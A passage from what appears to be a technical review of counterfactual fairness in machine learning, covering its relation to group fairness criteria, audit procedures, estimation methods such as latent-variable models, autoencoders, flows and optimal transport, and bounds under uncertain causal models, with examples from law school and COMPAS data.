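Silva agrees with Fawkes and colleagues that selection bias is extremely important, but he regards it as a problem for causal modelling in general, not specifically for counterfactual fairness. That is true, but it does not help someone who has to use the available datasets. Most of the causal models that Fawkes and colleagues found in the fairness literature assume independent background variables and an unconfounded protected attribute. A prediction that is fair according to such a model satisfies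 demographic parity in the data even if the model is wrong. Rosenblatt and Witter are therefore partly right about common practice, because the method may deliver only parity when the model is wrong.

### Other group criteria

If selection breaks the link with demographic parity, another group criterion may take its place. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, argue that the right one depends on how the data became biased. They consider three situations:

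- **Measurement error.** Race affects whether the police and courts record a crime, but not whether a person commits one. Counterfactual fairness then corresponds to demographic parity.
- **Selection on the outcome.** The records cover only people who had laboratory tests, and both having the disease and being well off make a test more likely. Counterfactual fairness corresponds to equalized odds, which requires equal rates of positive predictions among people with the same actual outcome.
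- **Selection on the predictors.** The records cover only one bank's customers, and both financial history and the protected attribute influence who joins the bank. Counterfactual fairness corresponds to calibration, which requires that people with the same prediction have the same rate of actual outcomes in each group.

The argument depends on which paths in the causal graph connect S to the part of a person's features that S does not affect, such as U in the running model. If there is only measurement error, this part is independent of S, so a prediction based on it satisfies demographic parity. If selection depends on the outcome, this part becomes associated with S, but only through the outcome, so the association disappears among people with the same outcome.

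To check this, Anthis and Veitch added an artificial protected attribute to the Adult data, created each type of bias, and trained a counterfactually fair predictor. The gaps between the groups were:

| Source of bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.091 | −0.816 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.132 | −0.002 | 0.223 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.004 |

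In each row, the gap is close to zero for the expected criterion and clearly larger for the other two. This supports the inference from counterfactual fairness to the group criterion. It does not test the reverse inference, which an auditor would need in order to establish counterfactual fairness from group data.

The correspondence between counterfactual fairness and calibration does not hold for every fair prediction. A predictor that gives everyone the same score is counterfactually fair, but it is calibrated only if both groups have the same rate of actual outcomes, and selection on the predictors generally makes those rates differ. The correspondence does hold for a prediction that retains all the information about the outcome contained in the features that S does not affect, such as the best estimate of the probability of repayment.

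The reverse step depends on three assumptions. First, the protected attribute S has no confounder. Second, among people with the same S, only the features that S does not affect carry information about the outcome. Third, the data are "faithful" to the causal graph, meaning that no variables are independent just because effects happen to cancel out.

Researchers usually defend faithfulness by arguing that exact cancellation is unlikely by chance. But Anthis and Veitch suggest that developers could achieve counterfactual fairness by training a model to satisfy the matching group criterion, and this training can produce cancellation by design. The rule X − 2S satisfies parity because −2S offsets the average effect of S on the score. If ρ is below 1, changing S still changes individual predictions, although their distribution stays the same. For this rule, assuming faithfulness amounts to assuming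 that ρ = 1, which neither the group data nor an experiment on S can confirm.

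## Estimating counterfactual predictions from data

No dataset shows what an applicant's file would have contained with a different S, so estimating a counterfactual prediction requires assuming some link between the actual file and the counterfactual one. Estimation methods differ mainly in the assumed link and in how explicit the assumption is.

### The audit step by step

Suppose an employer scores applicants with the rule Ŷ = 0.5X − 0.5, the regression from the running model that leaves out S. The auditor can run the rule and has the S and X of many applicants, but does not know how S affects X. For the applicant with S=1 and X=2.5, the audit goes as follows:

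1. State a causal graph. The auditor assumes S → X, with no confounder of S.
2. Fit the equations. Scores average 0 in group 0 and 2 in group 1, so the auditor writes X = 2S + U.
3. Infer U. The applicant's U is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5.
4. Change S from 1 to 0.
5. Recompute every feature that S affects, using the same U. The new score is 0.5.
6. Run the predictor on both files. It gives 0.75 for the actual file and −0.25 for the counterfactual one.
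7. Do the same for all applicants and summarise the differences.

Step 2 uses the assumed link. The data support an average effect of two points, and the auditor assumes that the effect is the same for everybody.

If S affects several features, the auditor recomputes causes before effects. For example, if schooling affects test scores, the auditor recomputes schooling first and uses the new value to compute the new score. If the file does not determine U, as in the Berkeley model, the auditor draws many values of U that fit the file and repeats steps 4 to 6 for each. The auditor does not need an equation for the outcome Y, because the predictor does not use Y as an input.

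### Summarising the differences

For numerical predictions, a natural summary is the mean absolute change, which is the average size of the difference between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions. It is 1 for the employer's rule. Without the absolute value it would be 0, because changing S lowers the prediction by one point for each member of group 1 and raises it by one point for each member of group 0.

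*Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2023) squares the differences before averaging them, which gives large changes more weight. If one prediction in a hundred changes by 10 and the rest stay the same, the mean absolute change is 0.1, the same as if every prediction changed by 0.1. But the mean squared change is 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

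For yes-or-no decisions, the auditor counts switches. A positive switch is a change from rejection to approval when S changes, and a negative switch is a change from approval to rejection. The switch rate is the sum of the two rates. If the employer approves everyone with a score above 1, the running model gives:

| Applicants | Positive switches | Negative switches |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 68.3% | 0% |
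| Group 1 | 0% | 68.3% |
| Everyone | 34.1% | 34.1% |

The two directions in the last row appear only because the auditor moves group 0 up and group 1 down. Nobody loses from belonging to group 1, although the row could suggest that some people lose and others gain. The rates therefore need to be reported for each group.

An auditor can also compare whole distributions of predictions. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that predictions must move to turn one distribution into another. For the employer's rule, the distance between the predictions under do(S=0) and do(S=1) is 1, the same as the mean absolute change. The Wasserstein distance can never be larger than the mean absolute change, because moving each person's prediction to its counterfactual is one way of turning the first distribution into the second.

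However, like other interventional contrasts, this distance can miss changes that cancel out. In the earlier model with a correlation of ρ = 0 between a person's two possible scores, the distance is zero for the rule X − 2S, even though predictions change by 1.13 on average. To check counterfactual fairness, the auditor has to compute the distance separately for each file and then average the results.

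### Three levels of assumption

Kusner and colleagues wanted to build fair predictors, which raises the same problem of inferring U from a file. They distinguish three levels of assumption:

- Level 1 uses only observed features that S does not affect. The analyst has to know which features these are but needs no equations. Many datasets contain few of them.
- Level 2 adds latent variables, such as ability, that influence the observed features alongside S. The influence is partly random, so a file gives only a probability distribution for U.
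- Level 3 writes each feature as a function of its causes plus an error term. The file then determines the error terms exactly, and the predictor can use them. This extracts the most information, but it assumes that each person would have had the same error terms with a different S.

Their algorithm, FairLearning, takes a causal model as its input and works in four steps:

1. For each person in the training data, draw m values of U from its distribution given X and S.
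2. Replace the person's record with m copies, each containing one of these values.
3. Train a model to predict Y from U and the features that S does not affect.
4. For a new person, draw values of U in the same way and report the average prediction.

Kusner and colleagues' Lemma 1 guarantees that a function of U itself is fair. But the last step outputs an average over guesses of U, and those guesses depend on the whole file, including S. In the earlier example with luck on the day of the test, such an average was unfair if the person's luck would have been different under a different S. This problem does not arise at Level 3, because the file determines U exactly.

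### The law school study

Kusner and colleagues first demonstrated the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The survey records each student's race, sex, college grades (GPA), law school entrance exam score (LSAT) and average grade in the first year of law school (FYA), which a school might want to predict before admitting someone. Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex affected all three academic measures, which left no features for Level 1.

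At Level 2, they assumed that a latent variable K, the student's knowledge, influences all three measures. With ~ meaning "has the distribution", N a normal distribution given by its mean and standard deviation, and b, k, r and t standing for coefficients, the model is:

- GPA ~ N(b₁ + k₁K + r₁·race + t₁·sex, σ)
- LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b₂ + k₂K + r₂·race + t₂·sex))
- FYA ~ N(k₃K + r₃·race + t₃·sex, 1)
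- K ~ N(0, 1), independent of race and sex

The Poisson distribution is a standard choice for modeling counts. Kusner and colleagues estimated K for each student with the statistical software Stan and then predicted FYA from K alone.

At Level 3, they dropped K and gave each measure its own error term:

- GPA = b₁ + r₁·race + t₁·sex + ε₁
- LSAT = b₂ + r₂·race + t₂·sex + ε₂
- FYA = b₃ + r₃·race + t₃·sex + ε₃

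The error terms are independent of race and sex but may correlate with one another. To estimate ε₁ and ε₂, Kusner and colleagues predicted GPA and LSAT from race and sex and kept the residuals. A student who scored five points above the LSAT prediction for their race and sex has ε₂ = 5, and under the model they would also have scored five points above the prediction for any other race. The fair predictor of FYA uses only these two residuals.

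They trained the predictors on 80 percent of the students and tested them on the rest. The root mean squared errors were:

| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Level 2 | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Level 3 | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |

Both fair predictors were less accurate than the unfair ones, and the stronger assumptions of Level 3 recovered some of the loss.

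To find out how unfair the first two predictors were, Kusner and colleagues assumed the fitted Level 2 model was true. They generated data from it twice, once with the students' actual race and sex and once with race or sex changed, and compared the distributions of predicted grades. Changing race shifted the distribution for the full predictor and, to a lesser extent, for the unaware one. Changing sex made almost no difference, because sex had little effect on the inputs in the fitted model. Its coefficients for GPA were 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women, and its coefficient for the LSAT was 1.1 for both.

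This comparison could not have revealed a mistake in the Level 2 model, because the same model supplied the counterfactuals. Kusner and colleagues defend the design by arguing that researchers usually assess causal methods on simulations in which the assumptions hold. Rosenblatt and Witter's later test of the residuals gives a reason to doubt the Level 3 assumptions. The comparison also used population distributions, so it would have missed changes that cancel out.

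In their supplement, Kusner and colleagues apply a similar latent-variable model to 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014. The police arrested 12.1 percent of the White men they stopped and 19.8 percent of the Black Hispanic men. Kusner and colleagues model arrests, searches and the use of force as depending on race and a latent factor called "criminality", which they assume is independent of race. They then estimate who would have been arrested had everyone been White. They do not claim a solid theoretical basis for this model. One weakness is that the records cover only people the police chose to stop. If officers stopped Black Hispanic men on weaker grounds, the latent factor would not be independent of race in these data, even if it were in the city as a whole.

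### Autoencoders that learn U

Writing equations by hand is impractical when a file has dozens of features, so later methods train neural networks, such as variational autoencoders, to infer U. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder network converts a file into a probability distribution over a few latent numbers, and a decoder network reconstructs the file from those numbers. Training favours accurate reconstruction and keeps the distribution of the latent numbers close to a simple one, usually a standard normal.

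*Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2020) uses a variational autoencoder to carry out the three steps of a counterfactual. The encoder performs abduction. The analyst then changes the sensitive attribute S, which the decoder takes as a separate input, and the decoder produces the counterfactual prediction.

This fails if the latent numbers contain the effects of S, because those effects remain after the change. One earlier autoencoder, mCEVAE, therefore penalises differences between the groups in the distribution of the latent numbers. Kim and colleagues object that the penalty also erases information that merely correlates with S. They use two sets of latent numbers: one is independent of S and helps to generate the features that S affects, while the other may correlate with S and generates the remaining features. In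 their example, a woman who went to a women-only school would have gone to a different school if she had been a man, but her year of birth would have been the same. The analyst has to decide which features S affects, like the school, and which it doesn't, like the year of birth.

*Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness* (2020) replaces the penalty with another network that learns to predict S from the latent numbers, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. This also works for a continuous attribute such as age, where there are no separate groups to compare. In *Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness* (2022), Xu, Li and colleagues have experts draw a graph of how broad concepts affect each other, for example that intelligence influences career. They then build the graph's arrows into the latent numbers. They argue that experts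 can agree on such a graph more easily than on one that covers every feature.

All these methods assume that the latent numbers correspond to the person's true background variables, but making them independent of S does not ensure this. Suppose that, in the running model, an autoencoder learns the latent number L = X for group 0 and L = 2 − X for group 1. L is standard normal in both groups, so it carries no information about S, and a decoder that knows S can reconstruct every score exactly. For the applicant with S=1 and X=2.5, L is −0.5, and decoding it with S=0 gives a score of −0.5 instead of the correct 0.5.

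Kusner and colleagues had already warned that this kind of independence penalty is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for counterfactual fairness, because a causal mechanism has to justify the model. Kim and colleagues prove that their method gives the right counterfactual effect if it recovers the joint distribution of the latent numbers and the data. The example with L shows that this condition is demanding. The networks' design and training determine which of the two answers the method gives, and an analyst cannot tell which it is from the reconstruction error alone.

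### Learning without a given graph

Ma, Zhang and Guo (2023), in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, try to avoid using a causal graph. They acknowledge that this is impossible in principle and rely on two general assumptions instead. First, nothing in the model causes S. Second, features that directly affect Y have the same relation to Y in every group, while the relation may vary for features that merely correlate with Y.

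CLAIRE begins with an autoencoder whose latent numbers are independent of S. For each person and each value of S, the autoencoder generates a counterfactual file by averaging 20 draws. A second network learns a representation that is similar for the actual and counterfactual files, and a predictor uses this representation. A further penalty discourages features whose relation to Y differs between groups.

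On the law school data, a predictor that gave every student the same grade had an error of 0.952, and a regression on all features had an error of 0.896. The Level 2 method had an error of 0.932, which closed about a third of that gap. The more accurate of CLAIRE's two versions had an error of 0.909, which closed about three quarters of it. On the Adult census data, the counterpart of the Level 2 method predicted income with 74.5 percent accuracy, no better than a constant prediction, while CLAIRE reached 78 percent. CLAIRE's predictions also varied about as little between counterfactual groups as those of the methods given a causal model.

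The evaluation of CLAIRE's fairness is weaker than it looks, because for the law school data Ma, Zhang and Guo took Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 model as the truth and compared distributions over the population. CLAIRE also has the same problem as the autoencoder, since its latent numbers can be independent of S and still give the wrong counterfactual. Its first assumption makes it reasonable to require that independence, but does not settle which counterfactual is right.

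They also measured the effect of a wrong graph, using synthetic data in which the outcome affects a feature X₂. When they gave the Level 2 method a graph with the arrow between the outcome and X₂ reversed, it used X₂ as if S did not affect it. The Wasserstein distance between its counterfactual predictions rose from 3.07 to 3.79, but its prediction error fell from 1.34 to 1.30, so choosing the graph by predictive accuracy would have led to the wrong one. CLAIRE, which received neither graph, had a distance of about 2.6 and an error of about 1.3.

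### Invertible networks and preserved ranks

A normalizing flow is a neural network that can run in both directions without losing information. Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera (2023), in *Causal normalizing flows*, train one to convert each file into background variables and back. In their design, every feature has its own background variable and increases with it. They assume that the background variables are independent of one another, which rules out hidden confounding, and that the analyst knows an order in which causes come before effects.

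They show that, under these assumptions, two models that fit the data equally well can differ only in the scale on which they measure each background variable. This difference does not affect counterfactuals, so both models give the same ones. People keep their rank when S changes, as in Plečko and Meinshausen's method, so the applicant with a score of 2.5 again gets a counterfactual score of 0.5.

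The flow has no separate equation for S that the analyst could replace. To carry out do(S=0), Javaloy and colleagues convert the file into background variables, then enter S=0 in the file and find the background value that produces S=0. They combine this value with the person's other background variables and run the network in reverse.

The assumptions, not the data, make the answer unique. If the true ρ were below 1, a flow would fit the data perfectly and still return the answer for ρ = 1.

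Javaloy and colleagues audited classifiers on German Credit, a dataset about loan repayment, with sex as the protected attribute. Because they knew only part of the causal graph, they grouped seven features into four blocks and specified the arrows between blocks. The features are discrete, so they added random noise between 0 and 1 to make them continuous. A person's category narrows their rank to a range, and the noise determines where in that range they fall. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025) also uses flows on German Credit and on Home Credit, another lending dataset.

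One of their classifiers, a support vector machine, had an unfairness score of 2.78 when it used every feature except sex, and 0.00 when it used the recovered background variables except the one for sex. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed about the same, at 77. However, the same flow supplied both the inputs and the counterfactuals. The background variables stay fixed when the flow changes sex, so the unfairness score would have been zero even if the counterfactuals were wrong. The score is also an average of signed differences between do(S=1) and do(S=0), so it is an interventional contrast.

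### Adversarial networks and reversed ranks

Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues generate counterfactual features without inferring U. A generator network takes a person's data and produces the features that S affects, once for each value of S. A second network, the discriminator, receives the actual features and the generated counterfactual and learns to tell which is which. The generator learns to make them indistinguishable, so the counterfactual scores of group 1 come to resemble the actual scores of group 0.

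Many pairings of individuals would achieve this. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues narrow them down by assuming that a single background variable determines each person's score, and that within a group the score either always rises or always falls with that variable. For a single continuous feature, they prove that each person's rank must either stay the same or be reversed, so that the highest scorer in one group would have scored lowest in the other. The applicant's counterfactual score is 0.5 if ranks stay the same and −0.5 if they are reversed.

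They handle the ambiguity by training ten generators and penalising the predictor for the largest mean squared change that any of them produces. The predictor minimises its prediction error plus λ times this penalty, where λ sets how much fairness counts. This protects against both possibilities only if the ten generators include both. It does not cover the cases between them, in which a person's rank would have changed partly at random.

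Their predictor also does not take S as an input, so in the running model it cannot compute the fair rule X − 2S. Under preserved ranks, a rule based on X alone is exactly fair only if it gives the same prediction for scores two points apart, which makes it useless for predicting Y.

With real data, Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues compared their predictions of reoffending with COMPAS, a risk score used by US courts. Their method labelled 35 percent of Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk, compared with 42 percent for COMPAS. This is an improvement in a group error rate, but it is not evidence about what the same defendants' predictions would have been with a different race. (Semi-synthetic data allow a comparison with true counterfactuals.)

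### Pairing people by optimal transport

*Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) replaces the causal model with a pairing of people across groups. Each member of group 1 gets one or more weighted counterparts from group 0, and together the counterparts must reproduce group 0's distribution. This requirement makes sense if the members of group 1, had they been in group 0, would have looked like the actual group 0, which is the ignorability assumption from the previous section.

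Infinitely many pairings satisfy the requirement, including a random one. Optimal transport uses the pairing with the smallest average squared distance between a person and their counterpart. In the running model, a pairing with correlation ρ has an average squared distance of 6 − 2ρ. This is 8 if the pairing reverses ranks (ρ = −1), 6 if it is random (ρ = 0), and 4 if it preserves ranks (ρ = 1), so optimal transport gives the rank-preserving pairing.

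With a single feature, the optimal pairing always preserves ranks. De Lara and colleagues prove that optimal transport also agrees with some causal models for several features, including linear models with additive errors. In other cases, the result can depend on the units of measurement. Suppose group 1 has one person with low grades and a low income and one with high grades and a high income, while group 0 has one person with high grades and a low income and one with low grades and a high income. The method will pair people with equal grades or equal incomes, depending on which feature has the larger numerical differences. Recording income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars could change everyone's counterpart.

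The method is appealing because it needs no causal graph. But it still makes a claim about how S affects people, because it assumes they would have changed as little as possible. The squared distance is only a convenient way to make that claim precise.

### Correcting an existing regression

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* applies transport to the predictions of an already trained model. It assumes that a student's file determines a latent ability, V, which is independent of S. Students with the same V can have different files because of luck, and the method treats this luck as a fresh draw when S changes. Under these assumptions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among people with the same V.

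The correction has three steps:

1. Find the student's rank among members of the same group with the same V, according to the original prediction.
2. Look up the prediction at that rank in every group, still at the same V.
3. Average these predictions, weighted by the size of each group.

Two students with the same V and the same rank in their groups then receive the same prediction. Few students share exactly the same V, so the method divides V into intervals. Wide intervals mix students of different ability, and narrow ones contain too few students to estimate ranks. With the best width, the guaranteed limit on unfairness shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of students, so halving the limit takes about eight times as many students.

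A user can also mix the original and corrected predictions. In theory, an equal mix leaves a quarter of the original unfairness and adds a quarter of the squared error that the full correction adds.

In a synthetic test, higher ability raised the observed feature in one group and lowered it in the other. An adjustment for demographic parity that ignored V paired high values in one group with high values in the other and left a quarter of the original unfairness. The new method removed almost all of the original unfairness, and its error was about 9 percent lower than the error from predicting with V alone.

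The law school results depend on how the researchers estimated V. They used Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 equations in one case and a variational autoencoder in the other. The table gives error and counterfactual unfairness relative to the original model, which has a value of 1 on both:

| Source of V | Method | Error | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 equations | Predict from V alone | 1.086 | 0.0015 |
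| Level 2 equations | Demographic parity adjustment | 1.052 | 0.088 |
| Level 2 equations | New method | 1.054 | 0.0091 |
| Autoencoder | Predict from V alone | 1.003 | 0.4 |
| Autoencoder | Demographic parity adjustment | 1.024 | 16.6 |
| Autoencoder | New method | 1.002 | 0.2 |

The new method reduces the measured unfairness with both estimates of V. The demographic parity adjustment reduces it by 91 percent with one estimate and multiplies it by almost 17 with the other. The second ratio may look extreme because the original model was nearly fair when measured with the autoencoder. Even so, whether the adjustment appears to make predictions fairer or less fair depends on which estimate of V is used.

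## Bounds and uncertainty when the causal model is not known

When an audit's result depends on an assumption that cannot be tested with the data, the auditor can report the range of results consistent with the data. The width of the range depends on which part of the causal model is uncertain. The equations may be unknown even when the graph is correct, as with the correlation ρ between a person's two possible scores. An unrecorded factor, such as family income, may influence two of the recorded variables. The graph itself may also be uncertain, as with the direction of the arrow between group and region in the lender example.

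### Response types

Suppose an employer approves everyone who passes a test. In group 0, 50 percent pass, and in group 1, 60 percent. Nothing confounds S, but the auditor does not know the equation for passing. Wu and colleagues deal with such cases by replacing the unknown equation with a finite list. Since S and the test result have two values each, the background variables can only determine which of four response types a person has:

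- passes with either value of S
- fails with either value of S
- passes only with S=1
- passes only with S=0

Let q be the share of people who pass only with S=0. Since the pass rate is 10 points higher with S=1, the share who pass only with S=1 is 0.1 + q. As in the earlier calculation with two approval rates, q can be anything from 0 to 0.4.

Half of group 0 failed, and a share 0.1 + q of the group failed but would have passed with S=1. An applicant in group 0 who failed would therefore have had a (0.1 + q)/0.5 chance of approval with S=1, which is between 20 and 100 percent. This range is wide, but it excludes 0, so the auditor can conclude that the decisions are not counterfactually fair.

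Wu and colleagues apply the same idea to every variable in a graph. The unknowns are the shares of the population with each combination of response types. The observed frequencies and the counterfactual effect are both weighted sums of these shares, so a linear programme can find the smallest and largest possible effects. The bounds are as narrow as the graph and the data allow, because the search covers every compatible model. The drawback is that the number of types grows very quickly with the number of causes. A binary variable has 4 types with one binary cause, 256 with three, and more than four billion with five.

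The calculation for the applicant assumed that each type is equally common in both groups. If a hidden factor influences both a person's group and their type, group 1's results are no evidence of how members of group 0 would have done with S=1. The applicant's chance could then be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

Wu and colleagues' own test shows this difference. They built two synthetic models with four binary variables: S, two features and the prediction. One model had a hidden confounder, and the other had independent background variables. They chose the equations at random and computed the true effects of changing S for each combination of the two features. (In the model with the confounder, they counted only some of the paths from S to the prediction.)

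| Features | True effect, hidden confounder | Bounds | True effect, no confounder | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination 1 | 0.15 | −0.45 to 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.09 to 0.50 |
| Combination 2 | −0.09 | −0.56 to 0.44 | −0.06 | −0.08 to −0.02 |
| Combination 3 | 0.06 | −0.51 to 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.28 |
| Combination 4 | 0.05 | −0.46 to 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.15 |

All eight intervals contain the true effect, but the four with the hidden confounder are each exactly one unit wide and include zero. An auditor who knew people's actual chance of approval and nothing about their counterfactual chance would get intervals of the same width, so these four could not have missed the true effect.

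Without the confounder, the bounds are narrow enough to decide two of the four combinations when the auditor tolerates effects of up to 0.1 in either direction. The prediction is fair for combination 2 and unfair for combination 3. With the same tolerance on the Adult census data, where the true effects are unknown, four combinations of age, education and marital status were unfair, one was fair and three were undecided.

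### Sampling models that fit the data

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim draw a large sample of compatible models instead of searching for the two extremes. They prove that, for discrete data, a background variable needs only a limited number of values to reproduce both the data and the fairness measure. For a group of four binary variables with shared background causes, 17 values are enough, one more than the 16 possible combinations of the four variables.

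Their algorithm starts with equally likely values of U and random equations. It then repeats four steps:

1. Assign each record a value of U, drawn from the values that fit the record in proportion to their current probabilities.
2. Start again from random equations and adjust them to match the records and their new values of U.
3. Draw new probabilities for the values of U, based on how many records received each one.
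4. Compute the fairness measure in the resulting model.

After discarding the early rounds, Rho and colleagues report the interval that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

This interval depends on the prior, the probability the algorithm gives each model before using the data. More data would not remove this dependence, because in the test example even an unlimited number of applicants would leave the chance of approval anywhere between 20 and 100 percent. A prior that makes all values in this range equally likely gives a 95 percent interval of 22 to 98 percent. A prior that strongly favours models in which nobody passes only with S=0 gives a narrow interval just above 20 percent.

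To test the algorithm, Rho and colleagues simulated 50,000 records with a protected attribute, a confounder, a mediator and an outcome, all binary. Instead of supplying the true graph, they used a causal discovery algorithm, which infers possible graphs from patterns of independence in the data, and assumed that the outcome does not affect the other variables. This could not rule out two hidden confounders that were absent from the true model, so the sampler had to allow for them. The 95 percent intervals for the direct, indirect and spurious effects all contained the true values. This is encouraging, but the test used a single randomly generated model, and it would take tests on many models to show whether the intervals contain the true values about 95 percent of the time.

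In *Beyond Bounds*, Kim, Cho and Lee (2026) argue that bounds are often too wide to be useful. They instead calculate the probability that a model is counterfactually fair, under a stated prior over the causal models that fit the data. Here too, the answer can depend entirely on the prior. In the earlier model with two possible scores per person, the rule X − 2S is fair only if ρ = 1, and the data have the same distribution for every ρ. An auditor who starts with a 50 percent probability that ρ = 1 will still have 50 percent however much data they see.

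### The COMPAS scores

Rho and colleagues then applied their algorithm to COMPAS, which scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. They counted scores above 5 as high and split every other variable into two values: race (African-American or other), age (under or over 30), sex, charge (misdemeanour or felony) and prior offences (up to two or more than two). The table shows how much each effect contributes to the gap in high scores, with signs set so that the three effects add up to the observed gap.

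| Comparison | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American minus other | 0 | 0 | 0.235 to 0.277 | 0.254 |
| Over 30 minus under 30 | −0.451 to −0.033 | −0.111 to −0.035 | −0.261 to 0.316 | −0.202 |
| Men minus women | 0 | −0.020 to 0.166 | −0.128 to 0.152 | 0.063 |

Rho and colleagues conclude that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race, but the zeros in the first row follow from their assumed graph. It contains no causal path from race to the score, either directly or through charges and prior offences, so race has no effect in any model that the sampler can draw. The spurious effect therefore equals the whole observed gap, which an auditor can calculate by subtracting one group's share of high scores from the other's. That gap is 0.254, and the interval of 0.235 to 0.277 reflects only statistical error around it.

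The discovery algorithm left some connections in the graph undetermined. Rho and colleagues settled them with background knowledge, for example that prior offences do not affect race, and allowed hidden common causes wherever they were possible. In the resulting graph, race and the score are associated only through such hidden causes. But the paper's introductory example has an arrow from race to criminal record, because a judge may treat the same act more strictly depending on race. Plečko and Bareinboim also treat prior offences as a mediator between race and the score. If the graph included that arrow, some of the 25-point gap could be an indirect effect of race, and COMPAS could fail the criterion.

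Rho and colleagues still regard the spurious effect as unfair, because an algorithm might infer something like a defendant's zip code and use it in a way that harms African-Americans. This is reasonable, but their description of the effect is misleading. They write that someone who was not African-American would have been about 23 to 27 points more likely to receive a high score if they had been African-American. The spurious effect compares different people, and in their graph, changing this person's race would not change the score at all.

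The intervals for age and sex are mostly much wider, because the graph constrains these effects less. The results for individual files also suggest that effects can run in opposite directions. Being a man would have raised the chance of a high score by 8 to 47 percentage points for women with a misdemeanour charge and at most two prior offences, but lowered it by 2 to 41 points for women with a felony charge and more than two prior offences.

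### Limits on hidden confounding

Bounds that allow any amount of hidden confounding can be useless, as in Wu and colleagues' test, but assuming no hidden confounding is often unrealistic. Sensitivity analysis is a compromise in which the analyst assumes a limit on the strength of the confounding, works out the worst case within that limit, and repeats the calculation with other limits.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, analyse predictors built from residuals, like the Level 3 predictor in the law school study. They assume that race affects college grades, G, and that race and grades both affect the entrance exam score, L. Their analysis has five steps:

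1. Fit equations for G and L as if their error terms were independent, and train a predictor on the residuals.
2. Suppose that the error terms have a correlation of p, and fit the equations again.
3. Use the new equations to calculate what each student's G and L would have been with a different race.
4. Run the predictor on the actual and counterfactual files, and average the squared differences.
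5. Repeat this for different values of p, and ask experts which values are plausible.

With more than two features, the analyst cannot simply set every correlation to the limit, because some combinations are impossible. For example, if one error term has a correlation of 0.8 with each of two others, those two cannot be uncorrelated. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore use an optimisation algorithm to search for the worst possible combination.

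On the law school data, unfairness rose sharply as p moved away from zero, levelled off between about 0.1 and 0.9, and rose again near 1. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the rise near zero comes from a slight error in the form of the equations and the rise near 1 from numerical problems. The curve was similar for a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, with three satisfaction scores as features and health as the outcome.

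A mathematical example supports their suspicion about the first rise. Suppose G = S + ε_G and L = S + G + ε_L, where the error terms each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. Regressing L on S and G gives coefficients of 0.5 and 1.5 instead of the correct 1 and 1. But the residual is ε_L − 0.5ε_G, which contains only background variables, so changing S does not affect it. If the equations are linear and nothing confounds S, a predictor built from the residuals is fair for every p. The unfairness in the experiments therefore probably comes from other features of the models, such as nonlinear equations or the penalty on large coefficients.

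In both datasets, the predictor appeared less unfair than two ordinary regressions, even in the worst case. However, Kilbertus and colleagues measured the regressions' unfairness differently, as the average squared difference between each regression's predictions and the fair predictor's for the same people. A regression can appear unfair on this measure simply because it predicts the outcome more accurately.

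Confounding of S itself is more dangerous. In the running model, suppose family income affects which group people belong to and accounts for one point of the two-point gap between the groups' average scores. Changing S from 0 to 1 would then raise a person's score by only one point, and the supposedly fair prediction X − 2S would fall by one point.

In *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel allow for this kind of confounding. A sensitivity parameter, Γ, limits how strongly hidden factors can be related to S. Suppose that half of the people with the same recorded confounders are in each group. If Γ = 1, the hidden factors give no further information about anyone's group. If Γ = 2, they can raise the probability of belonging to group 1 from 1/2 to at most 2/3, or lower it to no less than 1/3. For any Γ, Schröder and colleagues derive the largest and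 smallest possible direct, indirect and spurious effects.

In their synthetic tests, the bounds contained the true effects when Γ was large enough, while estimates that ignored hidden confounding were wrong. With real data, nobody knows how large Γ needs to be. A company that chooses a small value can make its model look fair, so an audit should report the smallest Γ at which its conclusion changes.

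Schröder and colleagues also trained a neural network to keep the worst case small. In one synthetic test, the direct effect could range from 0.06 to 0.14 for an ordinary network, from 0.05 to 0.06 for a network trained to be fair assuming no hidden confounding, and from 0.00 to 0.01 for their network. These effects are still averages over groups of people.

### When the arrows are uncertain

Sensitivity analysis of this kind still assumes that the arrows between the recorded variables are correct. Su, Tan and colleagues point out in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* that analysts rarely know the full graph. One response is to repeat the audit for many graphs. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) draw 100 random samples with replacement from the training data and run a causal discovery algorithm on each. Several graphs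 usually fit the same patterns of independence, so the researchers list all of these graphs, fit equations to each one and calculate how many decisions would switch. The analyst can also impose constraints, such as a rule that no feature affects S.

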